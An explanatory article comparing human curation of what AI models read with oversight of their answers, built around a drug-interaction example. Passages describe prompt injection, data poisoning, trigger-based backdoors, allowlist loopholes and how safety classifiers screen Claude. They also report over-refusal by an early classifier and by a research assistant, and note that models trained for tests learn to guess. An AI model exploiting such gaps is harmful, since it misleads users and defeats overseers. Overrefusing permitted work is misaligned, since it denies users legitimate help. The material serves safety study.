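# Human curation of AI inputs compared with oversight of AI outputs

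## How material reaches an AI answer and where people can check it

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people ask them medical, legal and technical questions that they once took to a reference book or a professional. People can try to make the answers reliable through input curation or output oversight. In *input curation*, people decide, directly or through rules they set, which material a model may learn from in training or read when it answers. For example, a hospital librarian might remove an outdated leaflet from a chatbot's document collection. In *output oversight*, people or software check the model's answers before or after they reach the user, as when a pharmacist reads a chatbot's draft reply before the patient sees it.

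Suppose a patient asks whether she may take metoprolol and verapamil together. Doctors prescribe both for high blood pressure and chest pain. Both slow the heart, and together they can slow it dangerously. Sridharan and colleagues tested several general chatbots on drug interactions, and the clinical review *Large Language Models for Adverse Drug Events* lists this pair among the critical ones that the chatbots often missed. The review dates from August 2025 and newer models may well do better, but they produce answers in much the same way.

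### Training

Developers begin with a training corpus, the body of text from which the model learns. It usually contains more web pages, books and articles than any staff could read. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model predicts the next token in a passage, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters (billions of internal numbers) to make the actual next token slightly more probable. After enough rounds, the parameters reflect much of what the corpus contained about metoprolol, both right and wrong, but nobody can read it back sentence by sentence.

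Before a training run starts, people can choose which sites to collect, which pages to discard and which reference works to add. Intervening is harder afterwards. If a curator then finds a bad page about verapamil, deleting it from the corpus doesn't change the model's parameters until the developers train again.

### Retrieval

Many AI systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system fetches documents relevant to a question and the model answers using them. This can change the answer substantially. *Development of retrieval-augmented generation–based large language model for drug-induced liver injury* describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4o rated how likely the epilepsy drug phenytoin is to harm the liver, on a scale where A marks a well-known cause. The model rated it D from its training alone, but correctly rated it A when given passages from LiverTox, a reference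 database on drugs and the liver.

In the first step of RAG, software splits each document into chunks, typically of 100 to 1,000 tokens according to *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026). A cut can separate a warning from the name of the drug it concerns. Muthyam (2026), in *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested different chunk sizes by putting 500 questions to a collection of 20,958 paragraphs. With chunks of 80 tokens, and with very short leftover pieces discarded, this preparation destroyed the answers to 23 questions, so no search could retrieve them. With chunks of 140 tokens, it destroyed the answers to three.

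Next comes embedding. A separate, smaller model converts each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers (384 of them in Muthyam's set-up) that places passages on similar subjects close together. When the patient's question arrives, the same embedding model converts it too, as *Reducing Redundancy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation through Chunk Filtering* (2026) describes. The software then measures how close the question's vector *q* lies to each chunk's vector *x*, commonly by the cosine of the angle between them:

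sim(*q*, *x*) = (*q* · *x*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*x*‖)

A value near 1 means that the two vectors point in nearly the same direction. The system takes the *k* chunks with the highest values. These values do not depend on whether a passage is true, who wrote it or whether a newer version exists.

A passage's resemblance to a question is also only a rough guide to its usefulness. For *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025), Kim, Sohn and colleagues built a medical RAG system of a common design that searched PubMed, 18 textbooks, clinical guidelines, Wikipedia and the reference work StatPearls. For each of 200 medical questions, experts judged whether each of the top 16 passages contained facts needed for an adequate answer. Only 21.8% of the passages did, and for 31% of the questions none did. For a question about whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned passages about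 the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and one of the two models tested included this material in its reply.

Last, the system joins the chosen chunks to the question and passes the text to the model. In *Query-Adaptive Semantic Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), for instance, the researchers placed five chunks in document order, added the question and had GPT-5 answer from that context. Supplying more chunks does not always help. When Muthyam went from two chunks to five, the search found the right paragraph for 83% of questions, up from 73%, but the score for overlap with the correct answer peaked at 0.54 with three chunks and fell to 0.43 with five. Muthyam used a small, older model with a limit of 512 tokens, so the score may have fallen partly because some text no longer fitted. Current models accept far longer inputs.

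The table lists the points along this path at which somebody could step in.

| Stage | What a person could do about the metoprolol question | Kind of measure |
|---|---|---|
| Assembling the training corpus | Leave out unreliable health sites, add drug references | Input curation |
| Adjusting the trained model | Train it to give more cautious replies about medicines | Change to the model |
| Building the document collection | Approve the current leaflet, withdraw the old one | Input curation |
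| Receiving the question | Block it, or send it to a nurse | Prompt screening |
| Fetching passages | Set a filter that drops unsuitable ones | Input curation (a borderline case) |
| Drafting the answer | Compare it with the leaflet, then correct or withhold it | Output oversight |
| After delivery | Audit the logs, contact the patient if the answer was wrong | Output oversight |

### Prompt screening and changes to the model

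Two of the measures in the table fall outside the comparison. Prompt screening acts on what the user types, while curation here concerns the training corpus and the retrieved documents. The EU's AI Act groups these materials differently. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines "input data" as data that a system receives or acquires and uses as the basis for an output. This includes both the patient's question and the retrieved leaflet, but the training corpus has a separate definition.

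The difference matters for security. In a prompt injection, an attacker writes text that gets the model to follow the attacker's instructions. The attacker may type it into the chat (direct injection) or hide it in a document that the system later fetches (indirect injection). The US standards institute NIST lists the two separately in its taxonomy of attacks, which the OECD summarises. Screening users' messages does not catch instructions hidden in a fetched document.

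Changing the model means altering its parameters or its standing instructions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare sample answers, and developers train the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. These judgements of sample outputs shape the model's later behaviour, but nobody checks the reply that this patient receives. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) classes such training, along with the hidden instructions that operators give a chatbot, as control rather than oversight.

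### Two cases on the border

Kim and colleagues tried to fix their system in part by filtering the retrieved passages. They trained a small language model on 3,200 expert-labelled pairs of questions and passages to answer "yes" or "no" to whether a passage contained supporting evidence. The filter checked the top 256 passages for each question and sent those it kept to the answering model. If it kept none, the model answered without any passages.

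This filter is input curation by the definition above, because it determines what the model may read, under a rule that people set through their labels. It also works much like an output check, because software inspects the product of an earlier stage, item by item, while the user waits. Manheim and Homewood describe the same ambiguity in a factory with a human quality inspector at the end of an automated line. The inspector can be seen as an outside overseer of the line or as one component of a larger system that includes it. Likewise, the filter checks outputs if the system under study is the search engine, but curates inputs if the system is the whole chatbot.

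Two ratios are the main measures of how well a filter or reviewer works. *Recall* is the share of bad items that a check catches, and *precision* is the share of flagged items that are bad. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong, and a check flags 80, of which 40 are wrong. Its recall is 40 out of 50, or 80%, so ten wrong answers get through. Its precision is 40 out of 80, or 50%, so a reviewer spends half their time on answers that were fine. The F1 score combines the two ratios as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is about 0.62 in this example.

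The same arithmetic applies to a search for good items. Kim and colleagues' filter also happened to score 0.62 when they compared its choices of useful passages with the experts'. That beat the untrained alternatives, but on a later set of clinical cases, 36.3% of the passages the model cited were still irrelevant, even with the filter and a better search query in place.

In the opposite border case, a pharmacist reads the draft reply about metoprolol, sees that it rests on a forum post, and rejects it without asking whether it is correct. She is overseeing an output, because she stops an answer that already exists, but her reason is a judgment about inputs. US guidance allows for both kinds of judgment. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out which programs that advise clinicians are not regulated as medical devices. It calls for clinicians to be able to review the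 basis of a recommendation independently, and it keeps under device regulation a program whose diagnostic advice draws on information from outside "well-understood and accepted sources". Rejecting the reply protects one patient, but if the pharmacist also has the forum removed from the collection, she is curating, which improves the material used for every later question.

### Three sources of trouble

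Bad answers have different causes, and neither kind of oversight reaches all of them equally well.

A source may contain an honest error, either because its author was mistaken or because the facts have since changed. *ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) gives the invented example of a purchasing agent, an AI system that approves vendors, which relies on an archived risk policy because the old and new versions are in the same index. A curator can catch this error if someone knows that the document is out of date. A reviewer can also catch it, but only with knowledge from outside the cited sources. Checking the answer for groundedness, meaning whether the cited sources support it, would not reveal the error, because the outdated policy does support the answer.

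Someone may also have planted the material. *Data poisoning* means placing material in a training or retrieval corpus to change a model's output. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a NIST report, includes it in its classification of attacks. A curator can reject a planted page because of where it came from, without knowing any pharmacology, an advantage she lacks with honest errors. She loses this advantage if the page came through a source she trusts and looks normal. A reviewer who knows the drugs would stop a reply that calls the combination safe, whoever planted the claim. Reviewers have more trouble with a *backdoor*, which is planted behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present, because any sample of answers without the trigger will look normal.

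A model can also misread a good source. In one of Kim and colleagues' cases, GPT-4o gave 400 mg as the safest single dose of ibuprofen, citing a study of how the body processes the drug. The study had used 400 mg doses but did not address which dose is safe. Vetting sources could not have prevented this error, because there was nothing wrong with the paper, but a reviewer who opened it would have found the problem in minutes. Omissions are harder to spot, because a reviewer who sees only a summary has no sign that a warning is missing. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance* reports that when Ying and colleagues had ChatGPT summarise drug labels, the summaries read well but needed careful checking for omitted safety information.

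In principle, curation can deal with honest errors and planted material but can do almost nothing about misreading. Output oversight can in principle deal with all three, but this depends heavily on whether the reviewer knows enough and looks at the right answers. The Poison Ivy reply fits none of these categories, because the search retrieved a sound source that was the wrong one for the question. A collection without Wikipedia might have prevented the error, and almost any human reader would have caught it.

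### When curation counts as oversight

Some lawyers and scholars use "oversight" too narrowly to cover both activities. Under the AI Act, human oversight of high-risk systems takes place while they are in use, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*. The people in charge must be able to monitor the system and to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. These duties start in December 2027 for one group of systems and in August 2028 for another, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. Organisations that use such systems must also ensure that the input data they control is relevant and representative, but the European Commission's *Article 26* lists this duty in a different paragraph from their duty to assign human overseers.

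Manheim and Homewood distinguish control from oversight by timing and level. In their terms, control is operational and acts before or during use to prevent failures. Oversight happens afterwards or at the level of policy and management, and it detects failures, repairs them and gives people reasons to avoid future ones. Curating inputs and checking outputs can each be either control or oversight. The librarian who withdraws a leaflet exercises control, and so, on most readings, does the pharmacist who must approve each reply before it goes out. A committee that reviews the librarian's choices every quarter exercises oversight, as does an auditor who reads last month's replies.

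Whether curation counts as oversight therefore depends on the arrangements around it. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sterz and colleagues argue that a person can oversee a system effectively only if she has the power to affect what happens, adequate knowledge of the situation, self-control, and the intention to do the job properly. For curation, the first two conditions require that someone can change the choice of sources and see what it is. According to Sulpovar and colleagues, most retrieval systems cannot show which version of a document informed an answer, who approved it, whether it was current at the time, or whether anyone has altered it since. A hospital that buys a chatbot with a secret source list is affected by someone's curation but cannot oversee it. Its pharmacist can reject a bad answer about verapamil, but she cannot find or remove the document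 behind it.

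## The case for controlling what goes in

People who favour input curation would rather remove a bad document than keep rejecting the answers that draw on it. AI applications are "ultimately only as good as the data they train on", according to Stanford Law School's 2023 *AI Data Stewardship Framework*, a set of recommended controls. Sulpovar and colleagues similarly expect the governance of the documents a model reads while working, "not model capability alone", to limit how far companies can trust AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on someone's behalf).

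### The argument

A document reviewed once can support many answers. AVA, the World Bank's research assistant, draws on a library of more than 4,000 reports. *Learning from AVA* (Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues, 2026) found that AVA's answers cited five documents on average, and LearnWorlds' *How the World Bank built an AI tool people trust* says the team has counted more than 20,000 queries. If that average held across all queries, each report supported about 25 answers. Reviewing documents saves work only when they are reused enough. If staff vet a thousand documents and users ask only fifty questions, reading the fifty answers would be less work.

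Prevention also doesn't depend on anyone noticing an error later. The AVA users whom Karnatak and colleagues interviewed typically opened a citation only when a claim was surprising, counterintuitive or numerical. They could easily have missed a plausible but outdated statement. A curator who withdraws the outdated report protects even the users who never check anything.

A curator can withdraw a retrieved document because it has a name and a location. If the system logs what it retrieves, the curator can also list the answers that used the document and warn the people who received them. An error learned in training is much harder to isolate. Under the Stanford framework, organisations should have "unlearning" methods ready as well as ordinary deletion. These methods are meant to remove the effect of particular data from a trained model.

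Finally, curation can still work where nobody can watch the outputs. Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computer. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rated twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of AI models after training. Fifteen are already supported by commercial technology, but the ones that rely on a provider's platform become less effective when people run a model on their own hardware. Material that the developer left out of the training corpus is still missing after the download. For this reason, the 2025 experiment *Deep Ignorance* filtered text about dangerous biology out of a model's training data.

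That last reason supports only the curation of training data, because anyone who runs a downloaded model decides which documents it retrieves and can delete the developer's list of approved sources. Withdrawing material later works well for retrieved documents but poorly for training data. These are two of the main attractions of curation, and an organisation that wants both has to curate the training data as well as the documents the model retrieves.

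### Vetted corpora

A vetted corpus is a closed collection in which someone approves each document before the system may use it. The Stanford framework admits outside sources only if their providers have accepted contractual requirements. It also calls for a licence check before data enters the collection, and for safeguards against outdated and poisoned data.

The next step is approval. ContextNest, the specification and software that Sulpovar and colleagues describe, marks each document as a draft or published, and passes only published documents to the model. Every document has a steward, whose responsibility may cover that one document, a folder, a subject tag or the whole collection. If several assignments overlap, the narrowest one applies. Under the "governed" setting, authors cannot publish their own work, even if they have a reviewer's powers. The software enforces this rule when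 a document's status changes, so nobody can get round it with an altered app. However, the default setting is "ungoverned", which approves every new document automatically. Sulpovar and colleagues also say the system offers no defence against a steward who approves misinformation.

A corpus can be called "curated" without a person having read it. *The Copy Ceiling* (O'Hare, 2026) describes a curated corpus of 8,138 pages written almost entirely by language models under O'Hare's direction. Software rejects logical contradictions, and a person must accept each change. However, the automated tests check consistency rather than factual accuracy, and the project documents no systematic human review of the content.

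Approving the right document does little good if the search returns last year's edition. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy that changes from "30 days" to "60 days". Both versions score almost the same against a question about the deadline. The paper also cites VersionRAG, a system that records how the versions of a document relate to one another. On a test of versioned documents, it answered 90% of questions correctly, compared with 58% for ordinary RAG.

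Two cities may issue nearly identical official rules, only one of which applies to the person asking. *Version- and Scope-Aware Question Answering over Normative Documents* (2026) describes a working system that uses software to identify each document's version and where it applies when the document enters the collection. The software sometimes gets these attributes wrong, so the system excludes a document only when its confidence in an attribute passes a threshold, and otherwise just adjusts the ranking. It then answers only if the remaining documents fit the version and scope the question calls for.

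Sulpovar and colleagues tested what happens when a search includes old versions of documents. They wrote outdated versions of six documents in a small invented collection and asked 30 questions on which the old and new versions disagreed. One AI model answered the questions and another graded the answers. The first model got 29 right with ContextNest's selector, which picks published documents by tag and type. It got 28 right with a keyword search that included the old versions, and 27 with the same search when they were excluded. Excluding the old versions did not improve the keyword search's score, though differences of one question mean little.

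The individual failures are more informative. On a question about the format of error messages, the search that included the archive retrieved the old standard, and the model confidently described a format the fictional company had abandoned. On a question about what defines the most serious class of incident, both keyword searches missed the right document, while the selector found it by its tags. The lead author's company maintains ContextNest, and the team chose the questions to expose stale versions. The team presents the result as a demonstration, not a benchmark.

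The last steps in the process are expiry and removal. An approval with an expiry date lapses unless someone renews it, so a forgotten document is excluded by default. This only works if the software checks the date before it supplies the document. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) examines whether five memory systems for AI agents stop returning a record once they have marked it as invalid. It calls for checking that a record is still current at the time it is read.

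To withdraw a document, a curator has to clear it from the search index as well as delete the original file, because its chunks and vectors may remain in the index. If they do, the system can still retrieve the document. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites research showing that most of a text can be reconstructed from its vector, so anyone with access to the vectors can read most of the document.

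### Allowlists

Nobody can vet every page on the web, so systems that search it often retrieve only from an allowlist, a set of approved sources that are usually web domains.

A list of approved sites is much more reliable as a setting in the search tool than as a request in the prompt. If a developer writes "use only PubMed" in the prompt, the model may not comply. If the developer puts PubMed's address in the tool's filter, the search service is supposed to exclude everything else before the model sees any results. The web search tool that OpenAI introduced for developers in 2025 had no such filter at launch. In the forum thread *Restricting Responses API Web Search to Specific Domains*, one developer worked around this by typing "site:" and an address into the prompt, and called it a "hack".

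Developers can now filter which domains an AI's web search uses. OpenAI's current search tool supports these filters, but the older preview version does not, according to its *Web search* documentation. OpenAI's list can hold up to 100 domains, according to LangChain, which makes software for building AI applications. Anthropic's *Web search tool* says a request can include a list of allowed domains or a list of blocked ones, but not both. An entry can be a whole domain or one section of it, such as example.com/blog. An organisation can also set a list for all its developers, which individual requests can narrow but not widen, according to a 2025 edition of the same document.

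A hospital would want to test these filters before relying on its own list of allowed sites. In the forum post *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*, an OpenAI customer reported that blocked domains appeared among the sources in 13 of 213 tests. This is one user's report, and it concerns a list of blocked sites rather than allowed ones.

A system may also have a second route to the web. Anthropic's *Web search and web fetch* describes a version of the Claude desktop app in which searches run on the model provider's servers, while a separate tool opens individual pages under the app's own network allowlist. Restricting one tool does not restrict the other. Anthropic's *Network requirements* describes a filtering proxy for code that Claude runs in the company's science product. The proxy is a program outside the model, and all of that code's network traffic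 must pass through it. By default, each user can add domains to the proxy's list, but an organisation can take control of the list.

An allowlist entry can let in more than its author intended. An entry for example.com also covers subdomains such as docs.example.com, according to Anthropic's *Web search tool*. On some domains, strangers can publish freely. The security company PromptArmor points out in *What domains should I add to my allowlist* that any customer of Amazon's cloud service, including an attacker, can create an address under amazonaws.com. PromptArmor is mainly worried about attackers getting data out, but a broad entry would also let their text in. Entries that name a specific subdomain or section reduce this risk. Look-alike letters are also a hazard, because a web address with a Cyrillic "а" looks identical to the real one, according to *Anthropic server tools*, a set of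 third-party notes by spinchange.

Even a correct and well-enforced allowlist has two limits that affect a vetted corpus less. Because it approves an address rather than a document, the curators may never have read the page, and the publisher can change it at any time. "Review once, use many times" therefore becomes a judgment about the publisher's reliability.

The list also has no effect when the model does not search. According to Anthropic, Claude answers directly when a question draws on "stable knowledge", such as established facts and the fundamentals of science. A question about metoprolol and verapamil could well count as stable knowledge, and the answer would then come from the training corpus, which the hospital never vetted. Developers can write standing instructions that encourage the model to search more readily, but nothing enforces those instructions either.

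### Provenance records

Curators also need to know whether the document in front of them is the one they approved. Provenance records help with this, starting with the content hash. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. If someone changes a single comma, the fingerprint changes completely, and in practice two different files should never share one. ContextNest uses a hash function called SHA-256 and links the successive versions of a document into a chain:

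*h*ₙ = SHA-256(*h*ₙ₋₁ : *c*ₙ : *n* : editor : time)

Here *c*ₙ is the hash of the content of version *n*, and *h*ₙ₋₁ is the previous link in the chain. If someone alters or backdates version 3, its link no longer matches and neither do the later ones. The chain can reveal tampering but cannot prevent it. An intruder who controlled the whole store could recompute every link, and then only a copy of an older hash kept elsewhere would expose the change.

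A hash alone does not identify a document's author. A valid digital signature shows where the document came from, because the publisher creates it from the document's hash with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. It also shows that nobody has changed the document since it was signed, but not that the document is true. If a manufacturer signs a leaflet that gives the wrong dose, the signature will still be valid.

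With Content Credentials, a camera or software attaches a signed record to a file of how it was made, which can include later edits and any use of AI. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry standards group, produces the specification, and publishers use it mostly for images, video and audio. A screenshot or a careless upload can strip the record out, so a missing record doesn't show whether a file is genuine.

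Dataset documentation describes a collection as a whole, including where the material came from, how the compilers selected it, what they removed and what they think it is suitable for. It is often the only record of provenance available for a training corpus, because checking each document's history would be impractical.

For every document the model receives, ContextNest's retrieval log records the address, version, author, last edit and time of access. It also records the current checkpoint, a snapshot of which version of every document was in force. An auditor can use these records to reconstruct what the model received months earlier.

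Asking the same question again is a poor substitute for a log of what was retrieved, because the results can change. Sulpovar and colleagues ran each of 50 questions 20 times through an embedding search over 1,060 documents, and the set of retrieved documents varied for 40 of the questions. They chose a coarse search setting and repeatedly rebuilt the index in a different order, so the result doesn't show how often retrieval would vary in ordinary use.

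| Record | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Content hash | The text matches the version that someone recorded | Who wrote it, and whether it is true |
| Digital signature | The holder of a particular key signed this exact text | Whether the signer was right, or had lost control of the key |
| Content Credentials | A signer attached this history to this file | Whether the history is complete and the content accurate |
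| Dataset documentation | What the compilers state about the collection | Whether their description is correct |
| Retrieval log, if intact | Which versions the model received | Whether the model used them properly |

### AVA, a service built on curated sources

AVA stands for "AI + Verified Analysis". The World Bank's Institute for Economic Development built it with the company Nouswise, and anyone can register to use it for free. According to the World Bank's *AVA* page, its library consists of official series such as the *World Development Reports* and *Global Economic Prospects*, along with selected other publications, with "no internet noise". Other organisations can suggest their own reports, which the team reviews for suitability before adding them.

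The page lists the series that AVA includes, but not the people who approved individual reports. The library grew from about 50 reports to more than 4,000 in one update on 9 July 2025. This suggests that the team relied mostly on the World Bank's own publishing process to vet them. The World Bank's *From Evidence to Impact* describes the reports as having "peer-reviewed conclusions". Admitting documents by publisher is a reasonable way to build a large library quickly, but it means the Bank is vouching for its own research.

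The builders' main lesson was about coverage, the share of users' questions that the permitted sources can answer. When AVA had about 50 reports, it declined between 40% and 70% of questions for lack of evidence, and some users went elsewhere. One interviewee said that if the refusals continued, "I'm just going to go and use Google". Karnatak and colleagues used the unanswered questions to decide what to add. After the July update, the refusal rate fell below 10% and stayed there for the rest of the study, although the team had not lowered the standard of evidence. Users then tended to take the remaining refusals as a sign of caution. The fall in refusals shows that the library covered more questions, but not how many of the additional answers were right.

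The builders also learned how much users trust a respected source. Of 118 users who completed a survey, 82% agreed that AVA's insights were accurate and trustworthy. One interviewee said that everybody knows the World Bank and knows that "all the information is correct". Karnatak and colleagues warn that such confidence can lead people to stop checking. If so, a good library may make its users less likely to catch the errors that remain.

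Evidence that AVA saved people time is weak. The team randomly assigned registrants to immediate access or a waiting list, and found no significant difference in the hours that the two groups said AI tools had saved them. Users who came back for more than one session reported saving about 1.8 to 3.3 hours more a week than those who didn't. But these people had chosen to come back, and the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard. Those figures come from the paper's results table, while its abstract gives a higher range of 2.4 to 3.9 hours.

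### When a model misuses a good source

The first objection to curation is that vetting the sources does not stop a model from misusing them, as GPT-4o's ibuprofen answer illustrated. AVA's builders loaded the same 300 World Bank documents into AVA, Google's NotebookLM and the AI search product Perplexity, with Perplexity's web search switched off. They then put 92 queries to each, some of which had nothing to do with the documents. When asked for a pizza recipe, Perplexity gave one and cited World Bank policy documents in support of ingredients such as yeast and flour. It attempted all 92 queries, while NotebookLM declined about 3%. AVA declined 11 queries, including all the unrelated ones. The builders were testing their own product against competitors, but the pizza citations are clearly wrong no matter who ran the test.

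AVA did better on these queries with the same documents, so the sources cannot explain the difference. Its builders credit its strict standard of evidence. After AVA drafts an answer, a separate model compares each sentence with the retrieved passages. It calculates what share of the claims have direct support and how far the sources agree, and AVA declines to answer if either score is too low. The leading example of a curated service therefore also uses software to oversee its outputs, and its builders describe curation and output oversight as parts of a single "trust pipeline".

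A good source may also never reach the model. O'Hare asked ten models questions about the curated corpus and counted how many of the expected names appeared in their answers. With passages from the corpus, the answers contained about 92% of the names, up from 27% without them. The passages contained 96%, so the models mostly repeated what they received. This supports the curators' view that inputs strongly shape answers, although it does not show that the models said the right things about the names. When O'Hare reworded the questions to avoid the corpus's vocabulary, the search missed relevant pages that were still in the collection, and the passages it supplied contained only 33% of the names.

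Supporters of curation can concede all this and still reply that a groundedness check doesn't help when the source itself is wrong. As Karnatak and colleagues put it, citations are "only as credible as the materials they point to". If curation has made the sources sound, a reviewer who finds a claim on the cited page has some evidence that it is true, and may not need to be an expert to check. A person or a program still has to do the checking.

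## The case for checking what comes out

A false sentence about verapamil in a training corpus does no harm until a patient reads an answer based on it and takes the tablets. Supporters of output oversight would therefore concentrate on the answers.

### The argument

Patil, Karabacak and colleagues (2026) argue in *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* that testing a model on its own can show whether its answers are plausible, but not whether it helps or harms patients once people act on them. The danger also depends on what the system may do without approval. If a chatbot sends messages itself, a clinician can't correct them first. Patil and colleagues want human checkpoints at set steps and a way to reverse serious actions.

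Reviewing the training data also reveals little about abilities a system gains later. Ansari points out that a modest model can do much more once its operator gives it tools and a lasting memory.

The next premise is that an output check can catch an error whatever its cause. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) traces false statements to initial training, later training and the writing of the answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show that normal training would lead a model to make errors even if its training data contained none.

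Their proof links writing to judging. Take a set of plausible statements, and call the valid ones *V* and the errors *E*. Any model that writes statements can also serve as a judge, which accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*| and otherwise rejects it. If this judge faces an even mix of valid statements and random errors, then

writing error rate ≥ 2 × (judging error rate) − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

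Here δ is the gap between how often the model writes the statements it would accept and how often they occur in the training data. It is usually small after the initial training. The ratio |*V*|/|*E*| is also small when a question has one right answer and many wrong ones. A model that often misjudges answers to such questions must therefore often write false ones. Birthdays are an example, because nothing else about a person predicts the date. If 20% of the birthdays in a corpus appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

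This result describes a model straight after its initial training. Developers can then teach it to say "I don't know", but nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for that answer. A model trained to score well on these tests learns to guess, and may still guess when a search finds nothing useful.

People also cannot read a whole training corpus. Ten trillion words is a realistic size for a large model's corpus, and someone who read 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need more than 300,000 years to finish it. People cannot read every answer from a popular chatbot either, so size alone is not enough reason to prefer checking outputs. But a reviewer can concentrate on the subjects people actually ask about and the answers that could hurt them, while a curator has to guess which sentences will matter.

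Finally, a developer can change a check without changing the model. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) says that retraining a model to remove a document's influence is often too expensive, and that the new model may produce something similar anyway. For example, a model retrained without a particular phone number may still generate it from what the model has learned about phone numbers in general.

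Cheaper methods adjust the existing model, with mixed results. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) found that many of them failed once the test included earlier conversation or prompts to correct an answer. The test covered only two mid-sized models and multiple-choice questions. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more promising design, in which researchers could switch off the part of a model associated with the Harry Potter books. With that part off, the model did about as well on the books' text as one trained without them. Developers have to build in the switch from the start, though, and most existing models have none.

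This last premise is a much weaker argument against curating retrieved documents, because a librarian can withdraw a leaflet in an afternoon. An output check also leaves the model unchanged. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers use the word "unlearning", makes this point about external filters. Such filters therefore do little for open-weight models.

### Checks that can stop an answer

A groundedness check starts by splitting the answer into claims. Suppose a chatbot writes that metoprolol and verapamil both slow the heart, but that the hospital's leaflet allows the patient to take them two hours apart. Software, usually another language model, splits this into three claims that each make sense alone: metoprolol slows the heart, verapamil slows the heart, and the leaflet allows taking the two drugs two hours apart. It then fetches the passage cited for each claim, and a model classifies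 the passage as supporting the claim, contradicting it or not addressing it. If the leaflet confirms that both drugs slow the heart but doesn't mention timing, the groundedness score is two out of three.

The operator decides what happens after a low score. The system might withhold the answer, delete the unsupported claim or have the model write a new draft. An average score is a poor guide here, because a 60% pass mark would let the reply through even though its one unsupported claim is the dangerous one. A stricter rule would require support for every statement about a dose or drug combination.

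Software can check a chatbot's draft against a reference database, whatever sources the chatbot cited. It picks out the drug names, converts brand names to standard ones (Isoptin is verapamil), looks up the pair in a database of interactions and compares the entry with the draft. This can catch an answer that accurately repeats an outdated leaflet, which a groundedness check would pass. It works best for facts that fit in a table or a knowledge graph (a network of terms joined by known relations). It works less well for advice that depends on a patient's history. If a pair has no entry, the two drugs may be safe together or the editors may never have considered them, so cautiously designed software treats the pair as unknown.

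A classifier is a program that sorts text into categories, such as permitted and prohibited. It gives each text a score, and if the score passes a threshold, the system can block the answer, hold it for a person to review, or pass the request to another model. A lower threshold catches more bad answers but also stops more good ones. When a biology classifier fires on Claude Fable 5, a model that Anthropic released in June 2026, the request goes to a model with weaker biological abilities, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Such classifiers are designed to detect dangerous content rather than false content, so a weapons classifier would not be expected to stop a reply that wrongly calls metoprolol and verapamil safe together.

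With human review before release, nothing goes out until a person approves it. Some hospitals use software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note, which the clinician edits and signs. Patil and colleagues warn that a clinician who reads too quickly may not notice that the draft invents a detail or omits a symptom the patient denied having. They also note that much medical use of AI now comes from patients consulting consumer chatbots directly, where no clinician reviews the answer.

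### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a well-documented example of automated screening, are meant to stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, began with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and prohibited kinds of content. It permits explaining high-school chemistry, for instance, but prohibits helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. A language model wrote sample questions and answers of each kind, and software created more by translating and rewording them. The team then trained two classifiers on these examples.

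One classifier reads the user's request, which makes it a form of prompt screening. The other reads Claude's answer as Claude writes it. After each token, it estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a threshold. Users can therefore see text immediately instead of waiting for a finished answer, but they may also see the beginning of a blocked one. During testing, a fault in the connection between the classifier and the chatbot let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer.

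An early prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for ordinary use. The team expanded the list of permitted content, reset the thresholds and made other improvements, which cut that to about 1.74% under the same constitution. A version that covered only chemical weapons raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 extra refusals. It increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

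The successor system checks each answer together with the request, because an answer can look innocent without the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that this caught more but took about 50% more computation than the older design. To reduce the computation, the system screens in two stages. The first uses a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that Claude computes anyway while writing. The probe adds almost no computation, so it can monitor every exchange. When its score is high enough, a separate classifier also examines the exchange, and the system bases its decision on a weighted average of the two scores. In a month of real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier.

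| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Share of real queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Older design, rebuilt for comparison | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading request and answer together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without the probe | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with the probe | 3.5 | 0.050% |

People hired to attack the final system found fewer serious weaknesses in it than in the earlier designs. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the system adds roughly 1% to the computation needed for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic.

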